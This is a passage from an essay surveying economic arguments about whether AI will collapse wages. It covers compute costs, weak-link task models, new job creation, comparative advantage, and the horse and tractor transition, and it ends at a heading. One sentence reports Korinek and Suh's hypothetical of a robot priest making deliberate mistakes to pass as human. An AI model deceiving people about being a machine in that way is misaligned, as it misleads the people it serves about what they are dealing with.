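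Counting the brain's operations is also a poor way to estimate what replacing a worker would take. The limit on a wage depends on how much compute a machine needs to do the job, which may have little to do with how the brain does it. A person doing a simple sum uses a brain capable of at least 10¹⁶ operations per second, while a computer needs only one operation. Other tasks have taken far more compute than anyone expected. Thompson and colleagues point to ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that test whether AI can work out unfamiliar rules. In August 2025, the best system scored 16% and the average person 62%, even though the cost per puzzle had risen more than a thousandfold. That score is too old to show what AI can do now, but it shows that on some tasks a large increase in compute can bring little improvement.

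Software matters as much as chips here. The discussants report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. That is about 14 doublings, roughly the current gap in computing capacity between the world's AI chips and its human brains. These figures support Restrepo's claim that machine capacity could come to dwarf human capacity, but they are little help in predicting when a particular worker's wage would reach its limit.

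### Who would receive the income

If nearly all income goes to owners of compute, it matters who owns it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Many ordinary savers hold shares in these companies, but 40% of Americans have no meaningful stake in capital markets, according to Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, whom Lichtenberg quotes.

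Restrepo suggests either paying everyone a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. Neither would need to cost the owners of compute much. In the example with 10,000 units of compute, a 1% tax on the owners' income would be enough to double the worker's income. He does not think money would solve everything, because work has also given people the sense that others would miss them if they stopped working.

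Workers might not have the power to obtain such a tax. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could become so politically powerful that workers would not even receive the value of what they produce, contrary to the assumption in Restrepo's model.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make this argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They compare AI to oil in countries where the government lives on oil revenue and has little reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Governments and companies that lived on income from AI would have similarly little reason to invest in people or listen to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument to culture and the state. Institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, who can strike, emigrate or refuse orders. If AI took over these roles one at a time,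 people could lose influence without any sudden seizure of power, and each loss would make the next harder to resist. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to weaken the laws that protected them.

Oil has not had this effect everywhere. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund. That suggests people would do best to secure a claim on the income from compute while employers and governments still need their work.

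## The case that tasks machines cannot do will keep labour scarce for decades

Restrepo asks what an economy would look like once machines could do everything. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, focus on the decades before that. They estimate how much automation has contributed to American growth since 1950, then simulate what would happen if AI continued the process or sped it up. They find that growth could eventually explode, but that the tasks left to people would hold it back for decades first.

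### Output as a chain of tasks

In Jones and Tonetti's model, production needs a fixed list of tasks, all of them essential. Either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Machines improve faster than people, so they become the cheaper choice for more and more tasks. But the tasks are complements, so the scarcest one limits output. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks "weak links", as in a chain. The quality of its other parts could not save the space shuttle *Challenger*, one of Jones's examples, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal turned brittle in the cold and leaked.

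Many of today's jobs are new, but Jones and Tonetti treat most novelties as new ways of doing old tasks, so the list of tasks can stay fixed. Farmers, for example, once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In a model where every task is essential, a completely new task could lower output, because it would be one more thing that has to get done.

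### What unlimited software would be worth

Suppose AI made software free and unlimited. Software makes up about 2% of US output. If a group of tasks accounts for a share s of output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, making that group unlimited multiplies output by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited software raises output by about 2%. With 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is 0.9%, and with 0.75 it is about 6%. At an elasticity of 1, no task is essential and the gain is infinite.

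They apply the same formula to all cognitive work, which they assume is half of what workers do and so about a third of output. Unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 19% if the elasticity is 0.3, by 50% if it is 0.5, and to 3.4 times its current level if it is 0.75. So the conclusion that AI would add little to output depends heavily on the elasticity being low.

### The evidence that tasks are complements

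Jones and Tonetti cite a literature review that put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.3, and two other studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. These are upper bounds for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to higher wages by handing whole tasks to machines.

Computing provides a more direct test. Its share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, firms would have spent a larger share of their budgets on it as it became cheaper. Instead, its price fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect if businesses also need many things computers can't supply.

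This is good evidence about the computers of the past 25 years but weaker evidence about AI, because computing's share also depends on how many tasks computers can do. When a machine takes over an office job, income that used to be someone's salary goes to the machine's owner, which raises the share. The figures also come from data published in 2024, before much of the recent spending on AI data centres.

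### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti study total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers, better education and more equipment don't explain. In US private business, it grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. They split this growth as follows:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

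The baseline, which includes people getting better at their tasks and any other improvements that affect all tasks equally, is at most −0.1% a year. Capital's share averaged 35%, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each was doing. Multiplying those two figures gives about 1.3%, and adding the baseline brings the total down to 1.2%. The gap between machines and people was more than 3 points in every industry they examined, and 9.5 points in computer manufacturing. To explain why the baseline is so low, they suggest that a graduate without a computer today is probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate in 1950.

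Handing a task to a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches when the machine costs the same as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti therefore ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. Productivity growth would have been 1.0 percentage point a year lower, an 87% reduction. Machines would have become extremely good at a few tasks while people struggled with the rest. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42%.

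*Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk the two gave in February, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. This is compatible with the 87% figure, which leaves out the contributions of education and added equipment. Those contributions made up part of the growth in income per person, which was about 2% a year.

### The two weak points

Jones and Tonetti say that their results depend on one "heroic measurement" and one "key assumption", which is that the tasks machines take over tend to use more labour than the average task still done by people. They defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, while things people find easy, such as walking and seeing, tend to be hard for them. If so, machines will first take over the tasks at which people are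 slow and expensive. They add that future research could test the assumption.

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate the share of tasks that machines do. The tool listed 100 or more essential tasks for each industry and estimated how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By its estimates, machines did about a third of tasks in private business as a whole in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement step the "weak link" in their results.

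In the paper's own checks, if the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines and people in private business shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and automation explains almost none of past productivity growth. Changing the elasticity matters less. If it is 0.1 instead of 0.3, freezing automation in 1950 would still have removed at least 57% of the growth. The estimated gap was also larger in the paper's January version, at least 5 points. The 87% figure therefore suggests that automation could have driven most productivity growth, but it is not a firm measurement.

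### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks, including tasks in research. Output grows, and part of it pays for more research, in a loop they call a flywheel. The loop slows down because tasks remain complements and ideas become harder to find. With the values they take from earlier work, the same percentage improvement needs eight times as much research each time the stock of ideas doubles.

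In the first simulation, AI continues past patterns, with machines still improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at its initial 2%.

In the second scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, approaches 10% by 2040, and becomes infinite shortly before 2060 if machines can eventually do every task. The infinite income comes from the mathematics, and physical limits would intervene first. The simulation begins in 2020, but actual growth did not jump to 4.2% that year, so 2060 means about forty years after the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry.

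Jones and Tonetti released another version in May 2026. Jones's slides from the same month show slightly faster growth but the same general picture. Incomes are 15% above trend in 2060 in the first simulation, and growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the second.

Even in the slow simulation, growth eventually climbs towards 19% a year, though this takes far longer than a century. Jones and Tonetti also measure the strength of the flywheel, and growth explodes if this number is above 1. It is 0.95 in the slow simulation and 2.06 in the other. By their approximate formula, raising the automation rate in the slow simulation from 1.7% to just over 1.75% a year would push the number past 1. That change would hardly alter the next few decades, but it would determine whether growth ultimately explodes, and it is much smaller than the likely error in ChatGPT's estimates.

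What happens to workers in the end depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest some that people may go on doing for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. They simulate three possibilities:

| What machines can eventually do | Growth in the long run, if AI continues past patterns | Labour share in the long run |
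|---|---|---|
| Every task | Explodes | 0% |
| Every task except a fraction that keeps shrinking but never disappears | Climbs towards 19% a year | About 63% |
| All but 3% of tasks | Falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve | 100% |

In the simulation that continues past patterns, the three paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so growth figures for the coming decades could not show whether workers would end up with all of the income or none of it.

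### What this means for wages

Jones concludes that weak links earn high returns because they are the source of scarcity. He points to radiologists, whose numbers and pay have risen since Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them. His explanation is that reading scans is only part of their job. He expects pay to fall in jobs where AI takes over every task, as may happen with Uber drivers.

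But scarcity protects only people who do the scarce work, and only while others don't crowd into it. To extend the cognitive-work example, suppose half of workers do cognitive work and half do other work, all for the same pay. Machines then provide unlimited cognitive work but take over nothing else, and the elasticity is 0.3.

| Situation | Output | Pay in the remaining human work | Labour share |
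|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.00 | 1.00 | 67% |
| Cognitive workers find no other work | 1.19 | 1.78 | 50% |
| Half of them move to the remaining work | 1.39 | 0.78 | 28% |
| All of them move | 1.48 | 0.37 | 17% |
| All of them move, and the capital used in other tasks doubles | 2.38 | 1.78 | 50% |

If no one changes occupation, output rises by 19%, electricians and nurses earn 78% more, and accountants earn nothing. If all the accountants retrain, output rises by 48%, but everyone's pay falls by nearly two-thirds because twice as many workers share the same amount of equipment. Pay recovers once investment catches up, as it does after the bout of automation in Korinek and Suh's model.

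Whether workers gain also depends on how well the machines perform. If AI did only as much cognitive work as people do now, output would stay the same, other workers would gain nothing, and the owners of AI would collect what cognitive workers used to earn. Benjamin Jones, another growth economist, similarly argues in his AI Frontiers essay *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) that bottlenecks could make automation good for workers, but only if machines vastly outperform them.

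Labour loses this protection once machines can do the last essential tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's full-automation case, labour's share of income falls to zero, much as in Restrepo's model. Jones and Tonetti's disagreement with economists who expect a wage collapse is therefore mostly about how long the last tasks will take to automate.

### Whether automation will stay this slow

Critics mainly object that the past is a poor guide to how quickly AI will take over tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as a way of measuring past automation but thinks it contains nothing specific to AI. He was responding to the January version, in which output was only 4% above trend by 2040. The computer-industry simulation in the March version partly addresses this objection, because it allows for a sharp break with the past.

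It does not deal with Coey's doubts about research. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments, in which case values estimated from past research would no longer hold. If each doubling of the stock of ideas made further progress four times as hard, rather than eight times, the strength of the flywheel in the slow simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. Coey acknowledges that it is still early and that the evidence for such effects so far is only a growing number of anecdotes.

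He also notes that the model lumps all ideas together, so it can't represent AI that improves AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this and finds that AI research has its own weak links. If the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, progress slows as people become the limiting factor. To sustain an acceleration, AI has to become more efficient as well as more capable, because automating more research tasks spreads the same stock of compute more thinly. Greater efficiency lets the same chips run more automated researchers. Self-improvement could therefore speed up automation a great deal, but it won't necessarily remove the bottlenecks.

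Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model as a third input, but this may change less than it appears to. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines already replace people completely at any task where machines are cheaper, and firms can build more machines by investing. A digital worker is a machine of this kind, so any difference would come from how many tasks it could do and how soon.

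The blog Bayesian Investor disputes this in a post from July 2026. Its author expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, and attributes almost all of the difference to robots. The author argues that AI became a general-purpose learner about a decade ago, so skills learned on one task now carry over to others, and the long tail of slow-to-automate tasks will not last. Jones and Tonetti's data would barely show this, because their series end between 2017 and 2023. The author predicts that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that by then they will outperform people at any of Jones's hard tasks that growth requires.

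To get from 81% of tasks in 2023 to 99% in 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining human tasks every year, compared with a historical rate of 1.7% and about 4% even in the computer industry. The post cites research on robots that learn dexterous movements and argues that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle, but it gives no figures for how much capable robots would cost or how reliable they would be. Jones points instead to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after driverless cars competed in a 2005 desert race run by DARPA, the American military research agency. But a self-driving car does only one task, so its history may be a poor guide if robots can transfer what they learn between tasks.

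*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI in research, describes another recent model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry simulation gives a similar result, with explosive growth even if the last human tasks never completely disappear.

### Whether the bottleneck will still be human

A bottleneck task, one that holds back the whole economy, is also the most profitable to automate. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task in fixed proportions, so nobody can aim research at the tasks that matter most. Coey thinks that in practice the incentive to target those tasks would be intense. Restrepo expects compute to move into bottleneck tasks as they become more valuable.

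In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), machines improve with data, and using machines for a task produces more data about it. When tasks are complements, firms put extra capital into the tasks with the least data, because these bottlenecks limit total output. Machines therefore catch up where they are weakest, and in the long run production can depend entirely on capital, even though the tasks remain complements. A low elasticity of substitution between tasks slows growth while some tasks are hard to automate, but it also increases the return to automating them. Windfall Trust's newsletter *Brief #13* concludes that bottleneck tasks may carry the highest risk of automation.

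How much weak links protect workers depends on why machines cannot yet do those tasks. If the obstacle is a lack of data or investment, high wages will attract both. More research may not automate tasks that people insist a human do, such as professional sport, but the rest of the economy probably does not depend on those tasks.

Coey also raises a possibility that is better for workers. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task, but people often work with AI on the same task. If people and machines did the bottleneck tasks together, better machines would make people more productive at the work that limits output. Growth would be faster than Jones and Tonetti expect, and it would still require people.

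Other things can be scarce besides labour. Bayesian Investor expects weak links to keep limiting growth after 2030, but thinks most of them will be things like energy supply. It argues that the elasticity would then hardly affect whether a shortage of labour holds back growth. Timothy Taylor, who edits the journal that published Jones's essay, argues in Conversable Economist (2026) that such limits will keep growth slow, because AI will not create more land or natural resources, and organisations and political systems are slow to change. These are good reasons to doubt an early explosion in output, but they do not keep wages up, because if electricity is the scarcest input, the high returns go to the owners of power stations.

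## The case that new work and human preference will keep people employed

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the set of tasks is fixed and machines gradually take them over. Other economists expect people to stay employed even alongside very capable machines. They argue that technology keeps creating new work, that the best machines will be more valuable in other uses than in replacing everyone, or that customers will still want a person.

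### How much of today's work is new

The US Census Bureau keeps an index of the job titles that people write on their census forms. When its coders keep seeing a title that fits no existing entry, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010.

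Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared successive editions of the index and discarded titles that only renamed an old job. They estimate that roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 were in specialties added to the index since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

The estimate is rough because the Bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title. If 30 of an occupation's 100 titles are new, the method assigns 30% of its workers to new work. The index also keeps titles that may no longer be in use, so it can't show how much old work disappeared over the same period.

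Many of the titles are less novel than they sound, because a new title often means that an existing trade needs new expertise or that a niche such as nail care has grown. "Solar photovoltaic electrician" entered the index in 2018, but electricians had been wiring buildings for more than a century. Completely new occupations are rarer. One example is "inventor of aeroplanes", which Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave as their occupation in the 1910 census, after giving "bicycle merchant" in 1900.

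Automation itself does not seem to create the new work. Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of what each occupation produces and what its workers do. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmenting nail technicians' work because it resembles what they sell, while a 1976 patent for a mail-processing machine counts as automating mail handlers' work because it resembles what they do. Occupations with more augmenting patents gained new titles and jobs, whereas automating patents brought no new titles and reduced employment. The results held when the researchers used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to separate the effect of innovation from other influences on employment.

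Automation appears to have reduced demand for workers more strongly since 1980 than before, while the boost to demand from augmentation has not grown, though the measures are too crude to be sure. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices, at middling pay. Since then, graduates have found new work mainly in the professions, and people without degrees mainly in low-paid personal and health services. A clerk who loses a job to software may therefore find that the new work requires a degree or pays less.

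*Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, quotes a study which found that employers had already created new tasks in overseeing AI, integrating it into their work and producing content with it. The study could rule out effects on average earnings or hours of more than 2% two years after the launch of ChatGPT. The blog's author, the economist Noah Smith, found it extremely hard in September 2026 to identify any occupation that AI had made obsolete, according to Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026). He thought AI could create at least as many jobs as it destroyed.

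### Whether machines would do the new jobs too

Korinek and Suh treat a new job, such as prompt engineering, as only a new combination of existing tasks. They divide an economist's teaching, for example, into steps such as recalling theories, preparing slides, reading students' expressions and adjusting the lesson. A machine that could do all such steps could do any new job made up of them as soon as somebody thought of it.

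The history of job titles can't refute this, because a solar electrician's work could well combine older tasks. People got the new jobs because no machine could do every step. Programmers usually had to spell out a task before a computer could do it, so people had a long head start in work that nobody knew how to reduce to rules. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, point out that modern AI can learn such work from examples. That could make the head start much shorter. In chess and Go, teams of people and machines outperformed machines alone for only a short time.

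Autor and Thompson still think AI could create work nobody can yet imagine, as few farmers in 1900 could have imagined software engineers. They borrow the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's example that if the ancient Greeks had automated everything they did, they would still have had no aircraft, telephones or penicillin. Someone has to think of such things, and people might also guide AI systems, interpret their output and decide which problems to solve.

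This is a good reason to expect new products, but a weaker one to expect new jobs. An economy with AGI could invent the equivalent of penicillin and have machines make it. New work would keep labour scarce only if it needed something machines could not supply. Knowing what people want might be one such thing, but it's unclear whether work that depends on it would employ most of the workforce. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still be working in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050.

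### Which part of a job the machine takes

Until machines can do everything, workers' pay depends partly on which of their tasks they lose. Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of clerk who both did routine work that computers could take over. Between 1980 and 2018, their fortunes diverged:

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| What software took over | Filing and basic arithmetic | Tracking stock and calculating prices |
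| What was left | Reconciling accounts and solving problems | Mainly counting and stocking goods |
| Change in wages | +39% | −13% |
| Change in employment | −32% | +175% |

Accounting clerks lost the easy part of their job. The remaining work required more expertise, so fewer people could do it, and those who could earned more. Inventory clerks lost the hard part, which opened the job to many more people and pushed down pay.

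To test this more widely, Autor and Thompson studied 303 American occupations over the same period. They measured the expertise a task requires by how specialised the vocabulary in its description is. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18% and its employment tended to fall. Separately from changes in expertise, occupations that lost tasks overall tended to lose both pay and jobs, as the displacement effect would suggest.

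The supply of qualified workers probably explains only part of the difference between the clerks. A 13% fall in wages seems too small to have nearly tripled the number of inventory clerks by itself, and online retailers were building warehouses at the time. Amazon became the second-largest private employer in the United States. It now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, which would take over the physical work that earlier software left to people. The remaining jobs could be fewer, more technical and better paid.

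The same AI system can therefore help one worker and harm another. A senior software engineer who no longer has to write routine code can spend more time on design, but for a junior engineer, writing that code was the expert part of the job. Autor and Thompson expect pay to rise for senior engineers and fall at entry level, where more people might be able to do the work. If AI could diagnose complex illnesses, doctors' pay might fall while nurses took on better-paid work, provided licensing rules allowed it.

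But expertise is valuable only while it is scarce. Autor and Thompson think most people might have nothing valuable to sell if machines could do both the expert and the routine parts of every job more cheaply than people. The theory of comparative advantage suggests they would still have something to sell.

### Why a better worker might still hire a worse one

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, assumes that AI may one day be better than people at every task. He compares it to an investor who types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary, because typing would take time away from making deals. The secretary has a comparative advantage in typing, which means that the secretary gives up less than the investor would to type the same letter.

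Smith applies this to medicine. Suppose a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour-long medical appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would waste $1,000, so it makes sense for the human doctor to see the patient even though the AI would produce five times as much value there.

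The human doctor's pay depends on AI's compute having valuable other uses. Suppose compute is so plentiful that the amount needed for one appointment is worth only $100 in its best other use. An AI appointment will then cost a little over $100. Since it is worth five times as much as an appointment with the human doctor, she can charge only about $20.

In an update to the essay, Smith replies that compute will never become worthless in this way. He argues that more AI makes society richer, and that a richer society spends more, which raises the value of whatever AI does best. He concludes that the cost of diverting AI to lesser work will rise without limit.

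A small model can test this. Suppose 100 people and some AI systems produce only engineering designs and medical appointments, and buyers always spend half their money on each. In an hour, a person can complete half a design or one appointment, while an AI system can complete 20 designs or 5 appointments.

| AI systems | Appointments an AI system can do per hour | Who sees patients | Hourly wage, in designs | Labour share |
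|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | People | 0.5 | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | People | 2 | 50% |
| 20 | 5 | People | 4 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 5 | People and AI | 4 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 40 | People and AI | 0.5 | 0.2% |

Smith's argument works well with up to 20 systems. AI does all the designs, people do all the appointments, and wages are eight times what they were without AI. But if 1,000 systems all did designs, appointments would be so scarce that each would sell for 200 designs. An owner who moved a system into medicine would earn 1,000 designs an hour instead of 20. Owners would therefore keep moving systems into medicine until an appointment sold for 4 designs, when both kinds of work would earn them the same amount.

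This is Restrepo's point that when a small country trades with a very large one, the large country's costs set the price of whatever the small country sells. An hour of AI time is worth 20 designs whether there are 20 systems or 1,000, so the number of designs given up by diverting that hour does not keep rising, as Smith claims it does. He is right that more AI does not by itself push the wage towards zero. In this example, the wage falls when AI gets better at the work people do. In the last row, a system does an hour of a doctor's work in a minute and a half instead of 12 minutes, and people earn no more than they would without AI.

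The example also leaves out competition for land and energy, which Smith considers the main danger. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed urban land and human care that became more valuable in other uses once motor vehicles arrived. Comparative advantage protects people if AI is limited by something people don't need, such as chips. But if AI is limited by energy, its owners could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or food.

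Smith thinks the limit on compute may well be chips. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making compute expensive. But Smith's 2026 introduction to a repost of the essay calls for laws to stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy that people need. His optimism therefore depends partly on governments passing such laws.

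Smith's argument is also closer to Korinek and Suh's pessimism than his essay's title suggests. He accepts that wages could fall suddenly when people lose the premium they earn for work only they can do, but he expects wages to stay above zero. Barnett points out that comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage that covers food. Comparative advantage could also shift faster than people can retrain. Smith imagines AI taking over medicine for ten years, until its compute is moved to more valuable work, but by then the medical schools have closed.

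### Jobs that people keep for people

People may keep doing some work because society or customers insist on it. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that machines could do but people choose to reserve for humans, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. Reserving enough of these jobs is one way to slow automation and so keep wages growing, but it sacrifices a growing amount of output.

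The share of tasks reserved for people could be small. In the earlier example with unlimited capital, wages kept rising until machines took over the last tasks. Under the policy that makes wages grow fastest, the share left to people halves roughly every eight years, and the whole workforce moves into the tasks that remain.

These results assume that tasks reserved for humans are as essential as any others, so that a richer society needs more judging and preaching along with more of everything else. If people wanted the same number of sermons however rich they became, reserving preaching for humans would keep some clergy employed but do little for other workers.

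Korinek and Suh give two reasons why society might abandon such reservations. If AI judges proved clearly fairer and more consistent than human ones, it could become hard to justify leaving decisions to people. Robots might also become hard to tell apart from people. For example, a robot priest could make deliberate mistakes to pass as human.

A survey by Simon Friis and James Riley offers some evidence of how firm these preferences are. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that 2,357 American adults rated occupations from a list of 940, first with today's AI in mind and then imagining AI that was better and cheaper than people at the job. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. A few occupations, including clergy, childcare and therapy, remained off-limits however good the AI was. The sample matched the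 make-up of the US population, according to the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026).

Restrepo doubts that such objections would last. Besides his example of the tireless AI therapist, he asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. The survey results fit his view for most jobs, since many objections disappeared once respondents imagined better performance, but they are evidence against it for therapists. However, respondents were only imagining the technology, and they weren't saying how much they would pay for a human instead. Someone who disapproves of robot childcare might still use it if a human nanny cost ten times as much. Public disapproval could matter more if it led to laws.

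In Restrepo's model, the cost of compute limits pay even in jobs that people still do, such as hospitality and live performance. But if customers would not accept a machine at any price, that limit would disappear and pay could grow with customers' incomes. Smith imagines a society so rich that people readily pay $300 for a haircut.

How much this would help workers depends on the share of income people spend on human service. In the earlier example, the economy has an output of 100 and total pay of 60. Suppose machines take over everything except services that customers insist on getting from a person, which make up 5% of spending. Output would have to grow twelvefold before total pay returned to 60. After that, pay could keep rising with output, and everyone might have a job. But if they all stopped working, the economy would lose only 5% of its output.

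## Whether past technological transitions are a guide

Machines have taken over one kind of work after another for two centuries, yet most adults still have jobs. Economists who expect labour to keep its value rely heavily on this record. Those who expect the opposite reply that horses also stayed in work through the age of steam, then lost it within a few decades. Outcomes for horses, farmhands, weavers, telephone operators and bank tellers varied widely, depending mostly on what other work they could do.

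### Horses

Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, just as farm horses became less important until tractors replaced them all.

Horse numbers were still rising when the first tractors went on sale. American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules in 1910, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) puts the peak at 26.7 million in 1918. The table shows its estimates of how much of the pulling power on farms came from tractors, alongside counts of the animals. Most of the counts come from *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture.

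| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | Under 3 million | 97% |

Off the farm, horses disappeared much faster. There were 3.45 million of them in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and only 380,000 in 1925.

The farm transition took longer partly because early tractors could do only some of a horse's work. The enormous petrol tractors of the 1900s could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops. The first small, agile model appeared in 1913, Ford's mass-produced Fordson in 1917, and the first general-purpose tractor, the Farmall, in 1924. Tractors supplied about two-thirds of farm horsepower by 1940 and nearly all of it by 1960. In 1954 the census counted 4.69 million tractors and about 4.1 million horses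 and mules, according to the farm-news outlet Southeast AgNet (2026).

In 1940, about four-fifths of farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules for the work the tractor did badly. By 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals did so for fewer than ten days a year. Horses did not become more valuable as the tasks left to them dwindled, because engineers kept improving the tractor until it could do those tasks too. For example, rubber tyres, which manufacturers introduced in 1932, made tractors much better at hauling.

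Keeping a horse also takes land. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that each mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. Between 1880 and 1920, working animals consumed the output of roughly 27% of harvested US cropland. Once a tractor could do the work, the farmer could use those three acres to grow food for sale. Cropland used to feed horses and mules fell from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960. Barnett's warning about wages below subsistence rests partly on the same competition for land.

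The United States had 5.3 million horses in 1999, about a fifth of the number on farms at the peak. Almost all of them were kept for recreation, for which a tractor is no substitute. This demand is roughly comparable to the demand for human workers in jobs that people may reserve for humans. It sustained a sizeable population of horses without making them important to production.

### How people differ from horses

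Critics of Leontief's comparison of workers to horses usually point out, correctly, that people own assets, vote, buy things and learn new work. Most of these differences protect people's income but do little for their wages.

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own machines, though ownership is very uneven. Someone with shares in a robot manufacturer receives dividends even if nobody would pay for their work, but the shares do not make their work more valuable.

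Voting mainly affects income too, because voters can demand taxes on the owners of machines and payments to everyone else. It can also affect wages, through laws that reserve jobs for people, set minimum pay or protect unions. Such laws can keep wages above the cost of using a machine for the same work, but only if employers can't get around the laws by switching to the machine.

Wages could collapse without ruining firms, although people often argue that firms need workers as customers. A sudden fall in wages could cause a recession, but in the long run the income that workers lost would go to others, who could spend it on yachts, data centres or more robots. That spending would support wages only if it went on things that people still make or do.

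The ability to learn new work directly affects wages. A horse could pull, carry or turn a mill, and engines came to do all three, whereas a person who lost one job could learn another that no machine could do. The tractor is a good test of how much this mattered, because it replaced people as well as horses.

### The move out of farming

By 1960, according to Olmstead and Rhode, tractors were saving American farmers at least 3.44 billion hours of work a year, equivalent to about 1.7 million workers. Some of the savings came from no longer feeding and grooming horses. The tractor accounted for at least 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Their figures imply that farm employment fell from about 13.4 million to about 7.1 million over those fifty years, or by 1.3% a year. The number of horses and mules on the same farms fell by about 5% a year.

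People who left farming moved to other work. Csorba notes that jobs outside farming, in the South and in the rest of the country, sped up the merging of small farms into larger ones, so better-paid work was drawing people off the land while machinery was pushing them off it. People kept leaving long after horses had gone from farms. Historical Statistics of the United States records about 16 million people living on farms in 1960 and fewer than 5 million by the end of the century.

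The slow decline in farm employment probably made the transition easier for workers. If a working life lasts 40 to 50 years, between 2% and 2.5% of workers retire each year, so farming could shrink by its average of 1.3% a year without dismissing anyone, as long as enough farmers' children chose other careers. The decline was faster after 1940, however. Staying in farming had its difficulties too. Land that had fed horses now produced food for the market, which Olmstead and Rhode think almost certainly lowered farm prices and added to the rural distress of the 1920s and 1930s.

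The shift out of farming is the strongest precedent for optimism, since it involved millions of people and a large part of the economy. But those people found other work because factories, shops and offices needed them for tasks that no machine could do at the time.

### Handloom weavers

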